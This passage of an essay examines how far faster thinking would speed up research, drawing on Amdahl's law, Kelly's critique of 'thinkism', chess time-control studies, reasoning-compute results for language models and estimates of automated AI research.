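One round of checking that catches nine mistakes out of ten raises this to 90 per cent, and a second round raises it to 99. A fast mind would have time for many rounds. But people are bad at noticing mistakes that come from a misunderstanding, because they still have the misunderstanding when they check.

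A faster mind also forgets and tires faster. An emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed would forget in nine hours what a person would forget over ten years, unless it had written it down. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's figure that mental fatigue reduces people's performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute. At that rate, the emulation would be 9 per cent less effective after what it experienced as 90 minutes of work, which would take about half a second of real time.

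An engineer could restart a tired emulation from a rested copy. Hanson expects emulated workers to do most jobs this way, using copies that start fresh in the morning and end or retire when the work is done, but such a worker doesn't learn from the job. An emulation could keep its memories instead, but Hanson thinks minds become less flexible with experience and would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. At a speed-up of 10,000, three centuries pass in 11 days. Vinge guessed that a fast mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, which at a million times normal speed is tens of thousands of subjective years. Nobody has lived long enough to test either guess. An emulation would probably need more than a fast computer to work productively on one problem for a thousand years.

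### Work that cannot be hurried

Many problems also need information that nobody has yet. In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the mistaken belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone "thinkism". His main example is ageing. No one could discover how the body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. Biologists would have to do more experiments, and thinking faster wouldn't make cells divide faster. Likewise, physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that a very intelligent machine would speed up science, but disputes that it would produce results within hours or days.

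By Amdahl's law, if thinking makes up a fraction f of a project and becomes k times faster while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If a ten-year project is 90 per cent thinking and 10 per cent waiting for experiments, thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the nine years of thinking to about eight hours but leave the year of waiting. The project would take about one year instead of ten. Thinking a million times faster would save only about another eight hours.

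| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 909 |

The first increases in speed bring most of the benefit. For the project that is 90 per cent thinking, thinking 10 times faster already gives more than half of the maximum possible overall speed-up. Only work that consists almost entirely of thinking, such as mathematics and some programming, would gain much from the enormous speeds in Bostrom's examples.

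### Getting more from each experiment

The table assumes that the scientists go on doing the same experiments in the same order, and fast minds would have good reasons to change that. If better planning makes the waiting m times shorter, the formula becomes

1 / ((1 − f)/m + f/k).

If the emulations in the ten-year project eliminate three-quarters of the waiting (m = 4), the project finishes in three months, about 40 times faster. Once thinking is nearly instant, avoiding one unnecessary experiment saves more time than any further increase in speed.

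They could avoid some experiments by getting more out of old results. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed and reading ten papers per subjective day would get through 100,000 in one real day, though it would not necessarily remember them. They could also run experiments in parallel, so that forty three-month tests would take three months instead of ten years. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that fields which depend only moderately on physical processes can spend more money on parallel experiments to make up for the delay. Smaller equipment would also help because it moves faster. Hanson calculates that the natural body for an emulation with a speed-up of 1,000 would be about a millimetre tall.

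Simulation is the most powerful substitute for experiments where it works. Kelly gave the idea of a machine solving protein folding in a few hours as an example of thinkism. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard test about as accurately as laboratory methods, and much faster. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. The case supports both sides, because AlphaFold replaced many future experiments but depended on earlier ones.

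A faster mind would still have to wait for some results. Finding out whether a drug is safe after five years of use requires people to take it for five years, because no simulation of the human body is good enough to replace the trial. Kelly is right about problems like these, but he is less convincing about science as a whole, since nobody knows how many of its experiments a careful thinker with unlimited time would have found unnecessary.

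### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

Enough computing power to run one person at ten times normal speed could instead run ten copies at normal speed, but the copies would need more memory. According to Grace (2015) in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, doubling an emulation's speed roughly doubles the computing it needs but leaves its memory about the same, while a second copy needs its own memory as well. At 1.2 petabytes per brain, ten copies would need 12 petabytes, while the one fast mind would need only 1.2.

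The fast mind also does at least as well on most tasks:

| Task | One person | One mind, ten times faster | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 1,000 exam papers, ten minutes each | 167 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Follow a proof with 1,000 ten-minute steps, each of which needs the one before | 167 hours | 17 hours | 167 hours |
| Interview ten people for an hour each | 10 hours | 10 hours, or about 1 if it can switch between them all | 1 hour |

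*Superintelligence 5* argues that, in general, a fast mind can do a group's jobs one after another without spending time telling colleagues what it has found. It considers one exception: people in a group know different things and approach problems differently, though copies of one person would at first lack this variety. An advantage of copies is that signal delays don't limit how many can run. If a brain can't run more than 100 times faster on a given machine, the only way to use more computing power is to run more brains.

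Adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In the same post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that where economists have measured research progress, it seems to grow with something like the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred copies would then produce ten times the progress. Hanson was answering people who multiply the number of emulated researchers by their speed and ability. By that reasoning, a million emulated researchers, each a million times faster and 100 times better than average, would be 100 billion times as productive as the thousand researchers then working on AI, and would do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. He replied that this would cost as much as employing a trillion people, and that much innovation doesn't come from formal research at all. He also forecast in that post that AI not based on brains would need centuries to reach human level.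 That now looks badly wrong, but his objections to the multiplication don't depend on it.

An organisation would probably use both if it could. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects leaders to run faster than the people below them, because a faster mind can out-think others in a negotiation or an argument, an advantage that is worth more when the stakes are higher. He also thinks organisations would be tempted to put faster minds on a project when they are competing to finish first, though something other than thinking speed may determine how long the project takes.

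### More thinking time at the chessboard

Chess gives some idea of what extra time is worth, because players have a numerical rating and a clock. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64.

A grandmaster who plays six opponents at once has roughly a sixth as long for each move. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that the world champion Garry Kasparov played only slightly worse under these conditions, about 100 points below his usual rating, even against strong players. They took this as evidence that experts rely mainly on recognising familiar patterns, which takes almost no time.

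Other researchers think time matters more. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) reports that time pressure substantially harms even elite players' performance, and cites many earlier studies with similar findings. *Intuition in chess* describes an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players named the first move they thought of, then considered the position for up to five minutes. In complex positions, players at every level tended to improve on their first choice.

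*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026) found that the longer professionals spent on a move in real games, the less likely they were to choose the best one according to a chess program. This doesn't mean that thinking made them worse, because players keep looking when they haven't seen a good move. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) notes that players train themselves to recognise the critical positions where extra time is worthwhile. Measuring the effect of time requires changing the time while keeping the positions the same, as Moxley and colleagues did.

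What would Kasparov gain from a large speed-up? *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) gives the program Stockfish 14 a rating of 3,544, about 700 points above the best human players. If every sixfold increase in thinking time were worth 100 points, a champion would need

6⁷ ≈ 280,000

times as long to play at that level. This is probably too optimistic, since the 100 points come from taking time away from a player, and adding time may help less. Chess programs show such diminishing returns. In experiments by Ken Thompson around 1980, looking one move further ahead added more than 300 points to a program that searched shallowly, but little more than 100 to one that already searched deeply. Each extra move also took several times as much computing as the one before.

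### Longer reasoning in AI models

Language models that reason before they answer show a pattern like the one in chess, where each equal gain needs a larger increase in time than the last. OpenAI (2024), in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reported that the accuracy of its model o1 on a difficult mathematics exam rose steadily each time the computing for each answer was multiplied by the same factor. The model got 74 per cent right with one attempt at each problem, and 83 per cent when its answer was the most common one among 64 attempts. Newer models get nearly everything on this exam right, so the pattern is now more informative than the scores.

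More reasoning can also stop improving a model's answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept a model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on the same exam rose from 50 to 57 per cent and then levelled off. When they forced it to continue too many times, it began to repeat itself.

Separate attempts at a problem help most when there is a way to identify the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model repeated chances to fix bugs in real software, where automatic tests show whether a repair works. The model solved 16 per cent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, a correct answer often appeared among the attempts, but voting and other methods of selecting it stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

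An emulated person might gain more from extra time than these models do, because the models' parameters stay fixed while they reason. A person who spends a year on a problem learns new skills, and that learning changes their brain. The results for repeated attempts probably apply better to emulated people, since ten copies of a person would also need some way to tell which of them was right.

### Fast workers in a slow laboratory

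AI companies are now trying something close to the thought experiments, by giving their own research to large numbers of fast digital workers. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, estimate what to expect by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing power:

- SlowCorp has 800 staff, none better than today's median researcher, and one week to work.
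- NormalCorp has 4,000 staff of the usual mixture and one year.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all as good as the best people today, and 50 years.

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers run 50 times faster than people. Most readers will agree that SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the difference is at least tenfold. They argue that AutomatedCorp should therefore achieve at least ten times as much as NormalCorp, since it would be odd if extra speed stopped helping at exactly the speed of human thought. Their best guess is 20 times as much.

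Greenblatt and Lifland consider several ways the comparison might fail. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the wheat, but 100 times the usual water would add little, because land would become the limit. Computing power could similarly limit AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments. They doubt that this matters much, because AI research has kept progressing while its computing power grew more than ten-millionfold. A week is also so short that SlowCorp's staff would spend much of it getting started. Even if their guess is right, AutomatedCorp makes only 20 times the progress with 2,500 times the labour, from 50 times the staff working at 50 times the speed.

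The early results are more modest. In 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 AI agents on its main research platform, but no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. By Amdahl's law, this is what one would expect if the agents made less than half of the work much faster and the rest still waited for people, experiments or computing power. It could also happen if the agents were as good as people. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that beyond 4,000 staff, progress grows with the number of workers to the power 0.3. Adding 30,000 workers to a company of 4,000 would then make progress

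(34,000 / 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 1.9

times faster.

This is evidence against the simplest prediction, that progress rises in proportion to the number of digital workers. It is weaker evidence about emulated people. An AI agent may write a program in minutes and still need a person to notice that it was the wrong program, while an emulation of an experienced researcher would presumably notice for itself. Anthropic's figure also combines the effects of speed, numbers and ability, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speed. And AI research depends heavily on experiments that take days or weeks of computing. A team of emulated mathematicians would be a better test of what speed can do, because they would seldom have to wait for anything outside the team.
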